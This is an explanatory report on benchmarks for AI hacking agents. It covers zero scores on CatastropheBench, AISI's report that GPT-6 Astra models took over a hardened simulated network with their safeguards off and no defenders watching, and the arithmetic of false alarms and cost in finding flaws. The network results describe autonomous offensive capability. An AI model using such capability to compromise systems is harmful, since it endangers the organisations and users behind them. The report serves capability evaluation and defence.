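In July 2026, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 made 19 runs each, and none succeeded. Claude refused in 10 of its runs, which leaves 28 attempts, enough to rule out a high success rate but not a low one. If each attempt had an independent 2 percent chance of success, all 28 would fail more than half the time. At that rate, a company that ran the same agent 100 times would have about an 87 percent chance of at least one success.

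CatastropheBench gives credit only for bugs that give an attacker full control, and most security bugs don't. A score of zero is therefore compatible with many discoveries outside the benchmark. ZeroPath itself cites Mozilla figures in which one AI model accounted for 271 of the 423 security flaws fixed in Firefox 150, and Firefox is one of the benchmark's targets.

ZeroPath intends the suite as an early warning of catastrophic capability. Scores of zero suit that purpose as long as someone keeps running the suite, but they don't help in choosing between models, because two models that both score zero are as hard to rank as two that both score 100. The July runs also predate GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show what the strongest models could do by December.

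#### The UK institute's simulated network

At the other extreme, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than the network that Claude Mythos Preview beat in April and, unlike that network, has no deliberately planted way in.

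*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute had spent five months building the test network, and its testers had not foreseen the result from earlier scores. Its chief executive wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

A modest improvement on each step can greatly raise an agent's success rate on a long task. If an attack has 20 steps and the agent must get every one right, an agent with an 80 percent chance at each step will complete the attack about 1 percent of the time, while one with a 99 percent chance will complete it 82 percent of the time. A suite that tested the steps separately would record 80 and 99 percent, which understates the difference between the agents on the full attack. Real agents can retry a step, so the arithmetic is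 only a rough guide.

The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the results don't describe the public versions. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no login details, but as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains, they effectively started as an attacker who already had a foothold. The next version of the test will cover breaking in from outside separately.

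*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the network had automated protection on its machines but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. It was also small, with no cloud services or real users. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, which would have given a security team some time to react. The test therefore can't show whether the models could do the same thing unnoticed in a real company.

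Other conditions may have held the models back. The institute gave them only a goal and no human help, and it considers their success a minimum estimate of what they can do. GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored zero, might also have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

### Flawed code is rarer outside the benchmark

Most benchmark cases contain a flaw because their makers started from one, while most deployed code has no serious flaw. As with the classifiers' F1 scores, this difference changes how useful an agent's reports are even if its abilities stay the same.

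Suppose an agent examines 10,000 modules, which are separate parts of a program. It flags 80 percent of the flawed modules and 5 percent of the safe ones.

| | Half the modules are flawed | One in 100 is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed modules | 5,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms | 4,000 | 80 |
| Safe modules | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| False alarms | 250 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 94% | 14% |

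In the first case, 4,000 of the 4,250 alarms (94 percent) are right. In the second, only 80 of 575 are, so a maintainer would read about six false reports for every real one. To match the first case's 94 percent, the agent would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 5 percent to about 0.05 percent.

The rarity of flaws can also change which agent is the better choice. A more cautious agent might flag 60 percent of flawed modules and only 0.5 percent of safe ones. When half the modules are flawed, the first agent labels 87.5 percent of them correctly and the cautious one about 80 percent, so the first agent scores higher on the benchmark. When one in 100 is flawed, the cautious agent finds 60 flaws in 10,000 modules, with about 50 false alarms. The first agent finds 20 more flaws but raises about 445 more false alarms, so most maintainers would probably prefer the cautious one.

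Requiring a working PoC removes most false alarms of this kind, which is a strong argument for suites that run the agent's answer. Some unwanted reports remain because an ordinary bug can also cause a crash, and most of OSS-Scanner's findings in curl were ordinary bugs.

A proof of concept doesn't reduce the cost of searching safe code. If the agent spends $10 on each module and detects 80% of the flaws, each flaw it detects costs $25 when half the modules are flawed and $1,250 when one in 100 is.

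### Budgets, people and earlier searches

Benchmark scores can underestimate what agents will find in software that is in use, because those searches often have much larger budgets than benchmark runs. OpenAI spent $1.2 million on the kernel alone. Price can also matter more than a small difference in score. On BB Arena, Claude Opus 5 solved one more lab than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but it cost $41.97 per solved lab, compared with $1.59 for DeepSeek. A defender with a fixed budget could run DeepSeek on many more programs and might find more flaws in total.

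People also affect the results by choosing promising targets, setting up the search and discarding bad reports before anyone counts the discoveries. ZeroPath points out that this makes it hard to separate the model's ability from the researchers' work and the harness they built. Human review can also limit the count. The number of confirmed flaws on Anthropic's dashboard, for example, depends partly on how many reviewers the company could hire.

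The number of discoveries also depends on who has already searched the code. Maintainers repair the flaws that agents report, so if a company runs the same agent on the same project a year apart, it may find 20 flaws the first time and two the second. Its benchmark score would stay the same, because the benchmark still contains its old flaws. ZeroPath expects other researchers to find many of the flaws in the newest versions of its targets before its own agents do, which is one reason it included old versions.
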